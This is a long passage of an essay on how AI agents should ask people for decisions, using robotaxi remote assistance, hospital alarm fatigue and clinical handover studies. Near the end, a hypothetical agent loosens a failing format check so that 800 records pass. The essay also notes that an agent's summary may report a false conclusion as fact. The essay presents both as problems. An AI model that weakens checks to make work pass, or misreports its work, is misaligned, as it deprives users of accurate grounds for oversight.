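Here the wait gets about 26 seconds longer every minute. If new questions then fell to 100 a minute, staff would still need 15 minutes to clear the backlog. In practice the growth slows because a waiting car doesn't send new questions, but by then much of the fleet may be standing still.

On an ordinary day, the same staff would seem more than enough. Suppose the cars send an average of 100 requests a minute for unrelated reasons, such as odd cones or a badly parked van. Because the requests are independent, their number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, the square root of 100. The capacity of 140 is four standard deviations above the average, so staff would hardly ever fall behind. In a blackout, however, all the cars in the area have the same reason to ask at the same time. The average doubles, and nobody can estimate the risk of that from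 the chance variation on ordinary days.

Software agents may be even more exposed to this, because copies of one model are likely to be unsure about the same things. If 300 of a company's agents depend on one payment service and it changes the format of its replies, dozens could send their users the same question within minutes.

A backlog also changes whether a question is worth asking. Under the corrected rule from the first section, the person's chance of being right must exceed the agent's by more than c_a/c_w, the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. Suppose an answer normally takes ten seconds and the cost of asking is proportional to the wait. After ten minutes of the surge, the wait is about 26 times as long. If a check previously had to raise the chance of a correct decision by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile, it must now raise it by more than 26, which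 is impossible if the car is already 75% likely to be right. Much of the harm from the delay also falls on people outside the company, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance.

The cars seem to have had no good fallback for a slow answer. McNamara writes that a car that loses its connection to the assistants can find a place to pull over. But Waymo says that during the blackout the assistants were still answering, but late, and the cars waited for them. Aurora's self-driving trucks have a broader fallback, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If an assistant doesn't respond for any reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

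In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Waymo classifies its system as level 4, which does not need a driver on standby. Smith also suspects that sorting requests poorly can make delays spiral, and notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer the car at the front of a line last, the cars behind it stay stuck even after their own requests are answered.

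### Telling the cars about the outage

In the example above, Waymo would need 43% more assistants to keep up with 200 requests a minute, and the extra staff would have little to do on most days. Removing 30% of the requests would let the current staff keep up. Waymo's main fix is to reduce requests. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout and send that information to the cars there. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that cars with this information no longer need to contact an assistant at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

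The fix is for staff to brief the cars, instead of the usual reverse, because in this case staff have context that the cars lack. A car that reaches a dark traffic light may not be able to tell whether only that light has failed or half the city has lost power. Staff can tell from the news or from hundreds of similar requests. They can then make one decision for the whole region, with more time to get it right than a remote assistant has for each car.

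However, a mistake in that one decision affects every car in the region. The cars also lose whatever protection the separate checks gave them, for example when a police officer is directing traffic at a dark intersection, as happened during the blackout. Waymo's cars still have trouble with officers' signals. In November 2026 the company recalled its fleet because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, although Rivers does not connect this with the blackout fix.

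### A wrong answer about a school bus

A prompt but wrong answer can do more harm than a late one. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so the law required the car to stop, and it did. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

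The car was acting correctly until it got the answer. It would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to retract its stop arms, so in this case asking the question led it to make a mistake.

The Board's report is preliminary and does not explain the assistant's mistake. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant replied, which may have suggested that its signals were off. The wording of the question may also have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were not active, and the question didn't mention that the car would drive on. An assistant might have looked more carefully if the message had asked whether the stop arms were out and warned that the car would pass the bus if they were not.

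Markey's report also raises the possibility that the assistant had no US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation seems very likely. The assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and a short delay would hardly matter because the stop arms stayed out until after the car had passed.

Markey's office also argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This criticism is fair, because the safeguard is weakest for this sort of question. A car can reject a proposed path when its sensors detect a cyclist there, but rejecting an answer is much harder when the car sent the question because its sensor data was inconclusive.

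The car could still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it was 90% sure the signals were active, and that assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time. It would then get a wrong "No" in 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8%, of cases, and a correct "No" in 0.10 × 0.98, or 9.8%. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

1.8 / (1.8 + 9.8) ≈ 16%.

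A car that always followed the answer would therefore pass a loading bus about one in every six times it received the answer "No", even though its assistants were right 98% of the time. Waiting for the bus usually does little harm, so the car should keep waiting or ask a second person. McNamara writes only that the software can reject advice "if it deems it appropriate", so it is unclear how much weight the software gave the assistant's answer.

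### The regulator's recall query

Waymo traced earlier school bus violations to a different cause, an August 2025 software release, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on before it had retracted its stop arm. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

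But Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. A recall query can lead to a demand for another recall, but opening one is not a finding that the fix failed.

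The Board is conducting its own investigation, which also covers a passing on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The Board's preliminary report describes a remote assistant's answer only for the 12 January incident, so it is too early to tell how many of the later violations began with a wrong answer. If a substantial share did, correcting the software's own judgment about buses will not be enough, and Waymo will have to change how its cars send questions to remote staff and how much they rely on the answers.

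## Hospital alarms that staff stop answering

For one evening during the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its remote staff could handle them. In intensive care, alarms sound faster than nurses can respond even on ordinary days, and nurses adapt by answering some late and others not at all. This is known as alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action.

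### How a monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways it raises alarms. Each measurement has a lower and an upper limit, and the monitor sounds a tone or shows a message when a value stays outside these limits for a few seconds. A separate program analyses the heart's electrical signal and raises an alarm when it detects an abnormal rhythm.

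When an alarm sounds, the nurse is often with another patient. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) notes that one nurse may have several monitored patients and has to choose between simultaneous alarms. At a children's hospital in Philadelphia, most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor". This was even less information than the one-line message about the database column gave. To learn more, the nurse had to leave one patient to check on another.

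Even at the bedside, the screen can mislead staff. Drew and colleagues show the recording of a patient who was probably brushing their teeth. The movement disturbed six of the seven heart traces, making them look like a life-threatening rhythm. The seventh showed a normal heartbeat, but the bedside screen displayed only two of the disturbed traces.

### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That was 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

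Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. A single patient, whose heartbeat registered weakly on most of the traces, caused 45% of these alarms, so the overall rate overstates the problem for a typical patient, though not by much. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

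The false alarm rate also depended on the type of alarm. About 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, a slow heart rhythm.

Many other alarms were correct but required no action. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Researchers therefore often ask whether an alarm was actionable, meaning that someone needed to respond, rather than whether it was correct. In the children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia, 76% of alarms for clinical conditions were correct but only 13% were actionable, and on an ordinary ward there, 1% were actionable.

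The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from a body that accredits US hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function and five needed extra care or a longer stay. The alert also describes a 60-year-old man with a head injury whose heart rate rose and whose blood oxygen fell. Alarms sounded, but staff did not respond for an hour, until another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

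Hospitals report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against drawing conclusions about their frequency or trend. The alert lists alarm fatigue, in which staff become used to the noise, as the most common contributing factor, but it did not cause all of the events. In 30 of them the alarm system was missing or inadequate, in 25 staff could not hear the alarms everywhere, and in 36 someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off.

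### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Better detectors would help, but even a good one gives mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose a monitor checks a patient repeatedly and there is a real emergency in one check out of 1,000. The monitor detects 95% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in only 5% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, there are then:

- 100 emergencies, of which it detects 95
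- 99,900 checks without an emergency, of which 4,995 set off an alarm

The nurse gets 5,090 alarms, and 95 of them, or 1.9%, are real. In general, if s is the share of emergencies that the monitor detects, f its false-alarm rate and r the share of checks with a real emergency, then

share of alarms that are real = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r)).

Detecting every emergency would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Designers who worry mainly about missing an emergency tend to set the limits tightly, which raises the false-alarm rate.

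The monitor in this example is still useful, because when it is silent, the chance of an emergency is about one in 19,000. But a nurse notices the monitor when it sounds an alarm, and 98% of its alarms are false.

### Whether false alarms make nurses slower

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at the Philadelphia hospital for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present, they measured how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door. They compared these times with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that needed no action.

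| Unit | Earlier alarms that needed no action | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

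In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after 80 or more such alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer. An average would hide much of this, and the slow responses are the most likely to harm a patient.

The pattern fits alarm fatigue, but it doesn't prove that the earlier alarms caused the delay. The sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be busier, or may have seen the patient minutes ago and know that a sensor keeps slipping. Four of the nurses also said they responded faster because of the cameras.

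A much larger study, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), examined written alerts in doctors' offices. It covered about 1.3 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or a cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, sent to 112 physicians and nurse practitioners in a network of health centres in and around New York. They typically accepted about one reminder in five and fewer than one drug warning in a hundred.

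Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for the low rates. Clinicians might have too much information, or they might get used to an alert and stop noticing it. If habituation were the cause, clinicians should accept a new reminder often at first and then less and less. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, followed that pattern, and late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

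The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference either. But clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The researchers defined a repeat as the same reminder for the same patient in the same year.

If the first figure describes cause and effect, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and acts on 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder lowers the rate to 14% and the number acted on to 0.56. That number peaks at about 2.8 reminders per visit, below the 3.2 that the median clinician in the study received.

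However, the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who got more reminders may also have had sicker patients or different habits. It treated repetition as a sign that an alert was useless, because nobody could review more than a million alerts by hand. It also could not separate careless dismissals from sensible ones. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) adds that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on exactly how it depends on the number of alarms. There is good evidence that people respond less when most alarms are useless, but the size of the effect is not well established.

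### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Nurses who stop answering alarms may have learned which ones matter, although the word "fatigue" suggests a weakness in the nurse. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding has been useful. An expert quoted by Relias Media says that hospitals don't really have a fatigue problem with ventilator alarms, because these are seldom false and staff respond to them.

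HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) describes a later study at the Philadelphia hospital that supports this view. Of 11,745 alarms, the researchers judged 50 critical, and nurses responded to those in about a minute on average. They may have recognised the sound or known which patients were unstable. But nurses also responded more slowly at the end of the working day. Good judgment alone doesn't easily explain this, because patients are in no less danger then.

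If 1.9% of alarms are real, checking one is worthwhile when a missed emergency is more than about 54 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. A cardiac arrest easily meets that condition, so a nurse who judged each alarm separately would answer nearly all of them. But at the rate in San Francisco, two patients produce 374 audible alarms a day. Spending two minutes on each would take twelve and a half hours a day, and the other patients would go without care. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their time responding to alarms.

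Nurses who can't answer every alarm need to be able to tell which ones are likely to be real. If 10% of alarms are real and a nurse answers a random 10% of them, nine out of ten emergencies go unanswered on average. If the alarm message gives only a room number, the nurse has to rely on what they remember about the patient. Adding the heart rate and how long it has been high would let them judge the alarm before leaving the room they are in.

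### Ways to cut the number of alarms

At Boston Medical Center, Deborah Whalen and colleagues changed a general ward's alarms for slow, fast and out-of-range heart rates to the "crisis" level. On monitors like those in San Francisco, the most critical alarms keep sounding until someone silences them. Staff have to respond to such an alarm, which gives them a good reason to correct a badly set limit. The weekly number of audible heart alarms fell by 89%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*.

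James Piepenbrink, the hospital's director of clinical engineering, says in PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* that staff also responded more, because every alarm that still sounded required action. The rational explanation would predict this, though it is his impression of a change his own hospital made.

The San Francisco hospital turned its alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a moderately fast heartbeat that starts in the lower chambers, into silent messages. Whalen's team had done the opposite, putting the same alarm at the crisis level so that nurses would be sure to see it. In San Francisco, the alarm had sounded 4,361 times in the month. About 95% of these alarms were false, and treatment guidelines advise against treating even the real ones in hospital. Drew and colleagues question why staff should be disturbed by something they should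 not treat. Silencing the alarm seems the better choice, but it removes only about 1% of the hospital's audible alarms.

Making monitors wait briefly before sounding can prevent far more alarms. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, so many would end before a delayed monitor sounded. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis by Welch, which found that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could prevent 70% of alarms. Welch used stored data, so the analysis could not show how the longer delay would affect patients.

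Even a reduction of this size may not restore trust. In the example with 5,090 alarms, removing 70% of the false ones and none of the real ones leaves 1,594. The nurse makes far fewer trips, but 94% of them are still for false alarms.

Staff can also set the limits for each patient. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) describes a study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15% cut the alarms that needed no action by up to 43%. In another study it reviews, alarms became more frequent after staff individualised the settings. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that alarm management had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms, so the large reduction in Boston is probably not typical.

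Many hospitals combine several measures, but in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found no proof that combinations work better than single measures, and little direct evidence that improvements last. A cheaper approach is to remind nurses how to manage alarms. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), response times fell by 15% to 23% in the group that used a reminder. A quicker response probably helps the patient if the alarm is real, but not if it is false.

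### Whether fewer alarms meant missed emergencies

Drew and colleagues give an example of how delaying an alarm could go wrong. Their monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times, not counting one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 25 episodes lasted ten seconds or more, and 12 lasted at least 30 seconds. Guidelines recommend treatment only after 30 seconds, but all 12 of those episodes were cardiac arrests, and delaying the alarm that long would have left staff with less time to respond. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of these alarms and still alerted staff to all 12 arrests.

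The best experimental evidence comes from a different device, the pressure pad that sounds when a patient at risk of falling leaves a bed or chair. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 hospital wards in Melbourne to use fewer of these alarms or none. Before the trial, hospital representatives decided that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 patient-days. The wards had about ten at the start.

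Wards that reduced the alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient-days, and the trial's results narrowly ruled out an increase of two. Wards told to remove the alarms completely had an estimated 0.90 more, and an increase of up to 3.68 remained possible. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often. The wards told to remove the alarms completely did so in only 29 of 45 ward-months.

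This result is reassuring about bed alarms but less informative about heart monitors. Pu and colleagues note that no earlier trial had found that bed alarms prevent falls. A nurse who isn't already in the room takes 65 seconds on average to arrive, by which time the patient may well have fallen. Removing an alarm that doesn't work is safe because it wasn't protecting patients, and that reason would not apply to an alarm that works.

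We still know little about how reducing heart monitor alarms affects patient safety. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies rarely measured what happened to patients, and they warn against treating fewer alarms as proof of greater safety. Ong and colleagues found little direct evidence on whether staff still noticed deteriorating patients. Emergencies are also too rare for a small study to show whether new alarm settings are safe. If a unit changed its alarms and then caught all 12 of its next emergencies, the new settings could still be missing up to 22% of emergencies, at the 95% confidence level.

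Keeping every alarm is also risky. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30. The worst was that staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled deterioration. Too many earlier alarms can therefore lead staff to miss an emergency, just as a silent monitor can.

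### How often an agent should ask

An agent that asks before doing anything risky can raise mostly false alarms, for the same reason the monitor does. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in a day, one of them harmful, and detects harmful actions as accurately as the monitor in the example detects emergencies. It then asks the user about 51 actions, 50 of which are harmless, and approval fatigue is likely at that rate.

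The rule for asking in the first section treats each question separately, and its cost of asking, c_a, covers only the time the question takes. Alarm research suggests that a needless question also makes the next answer worse. Suppose an agent asks ten minor questions a day, each of which takes a minute and saves three. Each is worth asking on its own, and together they save a net 20 minutes. The agent also asks one important question a day, and a careful check of it saves 200 minutes on average. If the minor questions lower the chance of a careful check from 90% to 75%, the user loses 30 minutes on average, which is more than the 20 saved. These numbers are invented, but the effect they illustrate means an agent should ask less often than the rule implies.

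Agents can use some of the hospital measures directly. The equivalent of delaying an alarm is to retry a failed step, or wait to see whether the problem persists, before interrupting anyone. This works for a dropped connection but not for a deletion, which may be irreversible by the time the agent asks. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. An agent could hold its less urgent questions until the user finishes what they are doing.

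Repeated questions are probably the easiest to remove. Drew and colleagues propose that a monitor that keeps raising the same alarm should point this out and offer to change the limit, then offer to restore the standard limit once the patient's heart rate has come down. An agent that has asked five times about the same harmless kind of file could similarly offer to stop asking. The later offer to restore the limit is important for agents too, because a permission that made sense during a database migration may be dangerous a month later, like an alarm that someone turned off and forgot.

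A developer should track the share of an agent's requests that needed a person, to find out whether the agent asks too often. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) describes a way to label hospital alarms by whether they were actionable, and reports that fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care are. An agent's request would count as needing a person if the user's answer prevented a mistake or supplied something the agent could not have known.

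The developer can't measure this share from users' clicks, because a user who approves everything makes every request look needless. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this problem by also counting an alarm as actionable if staff should have intervened but missed or misread it. A developer could similarly have someone with time and the full log review a sample of requests, including the approved ones. The reviewer should also check a sample of actions the agent took without asking. Otherwise the developer could improve the share by making the agent ask less, and nobody would notice the harmful actions that resulted.

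It helps to calculate the share separately for each type of request. In San Francisco, about two thirds of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation were real, but they sounded in the same units as thousands of others that were almost always false. If only one in 200 of an agent's questions about file names needs a person, but one in three of its questions about deleting data does, the agent should interrupt the user only for the deletions and list the file names in a summary to read later.

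## Shift handovers that brief the next clinician

A nurse whose phone shows only a room number has to rely on what they already know about the patient. At the start of a shift, that knowledge comes largely from the handover, a conversation with a colleague whose shift is ending. Researchers have studied handovers more thoroughly than most other ways of briefing someone who was not there.

A doctor starting a night shift is in much the same position as a person an agent consults. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes this doctor as taking on more patients than usual, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision from senior doctors.

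### The five elements of I-PASS

I-PASS is a handover format that a group of North American paediatricians developed for doctors in training, known as residents. Each letter stands for one element. AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes them roughly as follows:

1. Illness severity: the outgoing doctor classes the patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher", meaning someone who might get worse.
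2. Patient summary: what brought the patient to hospital, what has happened since, and how the patient is now.
3. Action list: what the incoming doctor has to do, with deadlines and a named person for each task.
4. Situation awareness and contingency planning: what might happen during the shift and what to do about it. A good plan has an if/then form, such as "if her temperature passes 39 degrees, take blood cultures and call me".
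5. Synthesis by the receiver: the incoming doctor summarises the case, asks questions and restates the main tasks.

### What happened in nine hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced I-PASS on children's wards in nine hospitals. They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the format, and counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. Research nurses searched the records and collected reports from staff. Two doctors classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

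| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 5,516 | 5,224 |
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Other injuries from care per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Length of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 min | 2.5 min |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%, or about one fewer injury per 70 admissions. The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant, so the improved handovers seem to have taken almost no extra time.

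The study had no control group, so anything else that made the wards safer in those months would look like an effect of I-PASS. The rate of unpreventable injuries held steady, which is some evidence that the wards had not just started recording fewer incidents. But it doesn't rule out another safety campaign, which would also have reduced only preventable injuries.

The results also varied by hospital and type of error. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, but medication errors, which made up half of the total, hardly changed. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining them fell from 43 to none, which a better handover alone seems unlikely to explain.

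### Later evidence

The same group then introduced I-PASS at 32 hospitals, including on adult wards. Starmer, Spector and colleagues report the results in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023). The share of spoken handovers with good contingency plans rose from 29% to 78%, and the share with a good restatement by the receiver rose from 31% to 83%. Residents reported 47% fewer injuries caused by poor handovers.

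That last figure is weaker evidence than the one from 2014 because it comes from a survey. Only 59% of residents answered, and they knew their hospital had just introduced a programme to improve handovers. Several of the researchers also hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to a separate team.

Staff can believe that a handover programme has reduced errors even when patients do no better. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 60% of the staff who answered a survey thought the new handovers had prevented errors and near misses, but hospital records showed no significant change in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium.

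*Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) found only two randomised trials of I-PASS, and neither showed a significant benefit for patients. One trial introduced I-PASS in six Argentine children's intensive care units in random order. Handovers became much more complete, but there were 60.4 preventable injuries per 1,000 patient-days both with and without I-PASS. The margin of error ran from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, which narrowly excludes the 30% reduction reported in 2014. In the other trial, intensive care staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* reports no association between I-PASS and shorter stays, less time on a ventilator or fewer reintubations.

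McCarthy and colleagues still rate the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors as moderately certain. They argue that outcomes such as length of stay respond too weakly to handovers, and that similar methods work in aviation. They also acknowledge that the evidence of benefit to patients comes almost entirely from the developers of I-PASS. Their rating seems slightly generous, given the Argentine result. There is strong evidence that a handover format and training make people pass on more of what the next person needs, but much weaker evidence that this reduces harm to patients.

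The newest evaluations are too small to change this. *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality*, a 2026 audit, covered 13 clinicians, who answered questions before their training and about a week after it.

### Which elements do the work

The nine hospitals introduced the format at the same time as new forms, a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, feedback from senior doctors who watched handovers, and a poster campaign, so nobody can tell from the results which of these mattered. Comparing the studies that McCarthy and colleagues reviewed gives a few clues.

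A handover form probably achieves little without training. In a German trial, 61 intensive care doctors received a handover checklist on a tablet with only brief instructions. Their patients did no better than when the tablets showed a checklist about topics such as insurance and vaccinations. The trial measured deaths, readmissions and length of stay, so it could have missed a reduction in less serious errors.

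There is also weak evidence that contingency plans matter more than having the receiver restate the case. Before I-PASS, its developers tested an earlier format on two wards, and errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. That format included "upcoming possibilities with a plan", but it ended with "any questions?" instead of the restatement used in I-PASS. In the Argentine trial, restatement was among the elements that improved most, contingency planning remained the hardest, and injuries did not fall. But these studies differ in many other ways, including that the two wards also moved their handovers to a quiet room.

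Contingency plans may help for two reasons. The outgoing doctor has to think about how the case could go wrong, which can reveal gaps in what they know. The plan also lets someone who knows the patient make a decision in advance, without hurry, that a stranger would otherwise have to make at night. An agent's user can also plan for problems in advance, before turning to other work. If the user of the shop's agent had told it to stop whenever rows failed a check, the agent would not have had to choose between loosening the check and asking.

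When the incoming doctor restates the case, the outgoing doctor can hear misunderstandings and correct them. Asking "Any questions?" works less well, because someone who has misunderstood the case often doesn't know they have a question to ask.

But people tend to leave out the receiver's restatement. For *Impact of implementing a structured patient handoff on communication*, Gómez Lund, Jorro Barón and García Roig (2025) observed residents in an Argentine children's ward before and after I-PASS training. Handovers that covered possible complications rose from 12% to 42%, but adequate summaries by the receiver went from 3 in 232 handovers to none in 245. Handovers also got shorter, and the researchers suggest the missing summaries may be part of the reason. The 32 hospitals did much better with 18 months of coaching. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine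 Unit*, an audit in Sudan, suggests having senior doctors present may have helped. Software has an advantage here because an agent can refuse to continue until the user has written something.

### A request rewritten as a handover

Suppose the shop's agent has reached the script that deletes the old "region_code" column, and sends the user the question "Approve running the migration?" Written as a handover, the request might look like this:

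| Part | Text of the message |
|---|---|
| Stakes | High. The next step permanently deletes the region codes from the old customer table. |
| Goal | Move all customer records to the new database so that the shop can close the old one. |
| Done so far | The agent has copied all 40,000 region codes. 800 of them failed a format check and went through only after the agent loosened it. |
| Uncertain | Nobody has compared those 800 codes with the originals. The agent can't see whether any reports still use the old column. |
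| Options | (a) Delete now. The old table is ready to close, but reports that use the column will stop working and any wrong codes will be hard to correct. (b) Keep the column for a month. Nothing breaks, but the shop has two copies to maintain. (c) Compare the 800 codes first. This takes ten minutes and doesn't settle the question about reports. |
| Without an answer | The agent keeps the column and continues with the order records. |
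| Question | Which option do you want, and what could go wrong if you choose it? Please answer in your own words. |

The message takes about a minute to read. The first three rows correspond to illness severity and the patient summary, and the next three to the action list and contingency plans. The last row serves the same purpose as the receiver's restatement. The message also contains no recommendation, so the user has no proposal to agree with.

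A user who replies "delete it, everything has been copied" has missed the 800 codes. The agent should point out the missed codes instead of running the script. Another user may start to write what could go wrong and remember the accounts department's monthly report. If the message had offered only an "approve" button, both users might have clicked it, and the agent could not have told them apart.

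Writing an answer takes longer than clicking, so it isn't worth requiring for every decision. Suppose one user in five misunderstands the message. Those who understand it decide correctly 98% of the time and the others 50%, so the overall chance of a correct decision is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 88.4%.

If the written answer exposes three quarters of the misunderstandings and the agent clears them up, only one user in twenty still misunderstands, and the chance of a correct decision rises by 7.2 percentage points to 95.6%. An answer that takes two extra minutes is then worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about 28 minutes (2/0.072). Wrongly deleting the column would easily waste more than that, but wrongly renaming a file usually would not. An agent that required written answers all day would also cause the kind of fatigue that hospital alarms do.

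All of this is extrapolated from medicine. The studies tested conversations between doctors who had similar training and had practised the format, while the shop's user may know little about databases and hasn't practised the format. The incoming doctor also takes over the patient for a whole shift, while the user makes one decision and returns to other work. Experiments on how to display agents' work to the people who check it provide more direct evidence, though they test different designs.

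### When the summary contains the mistake

A handover transfers accountability as well as information. A doctor who doesn't mention an error at handover has to face the same colleagues the next day, when they may well have found it. An agent has no such reason to be careful, and once the user has approved the deletion, the user, not the agent, has to explain it to the accounts department.

Accountability doesn't make doctors' handovers accurate, though. Gómez Lund and colleagues cite earlier research in which four out of five handover sheets contained at least one error, most often a missing medication. But the incoming doctor can examine the patient and notice the error. The shop's user could check the database, but will probably rely on the agent's message.

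The message is least reliable when the user needs it most. If the agent wrongly concludes that it has copied every code correctly, it will propose the deletion on that basis and report the conclusion as fact. Having the user restate the message doesn't catch the error, because a user can accurately restate a false account.

The rule for asking from the first section can show how much this matters. Let p again be the agent's chance of being right, and q the share of its mistakes that its message conceals in this way. Even a user who catches every other mistake is then better than the agent by only

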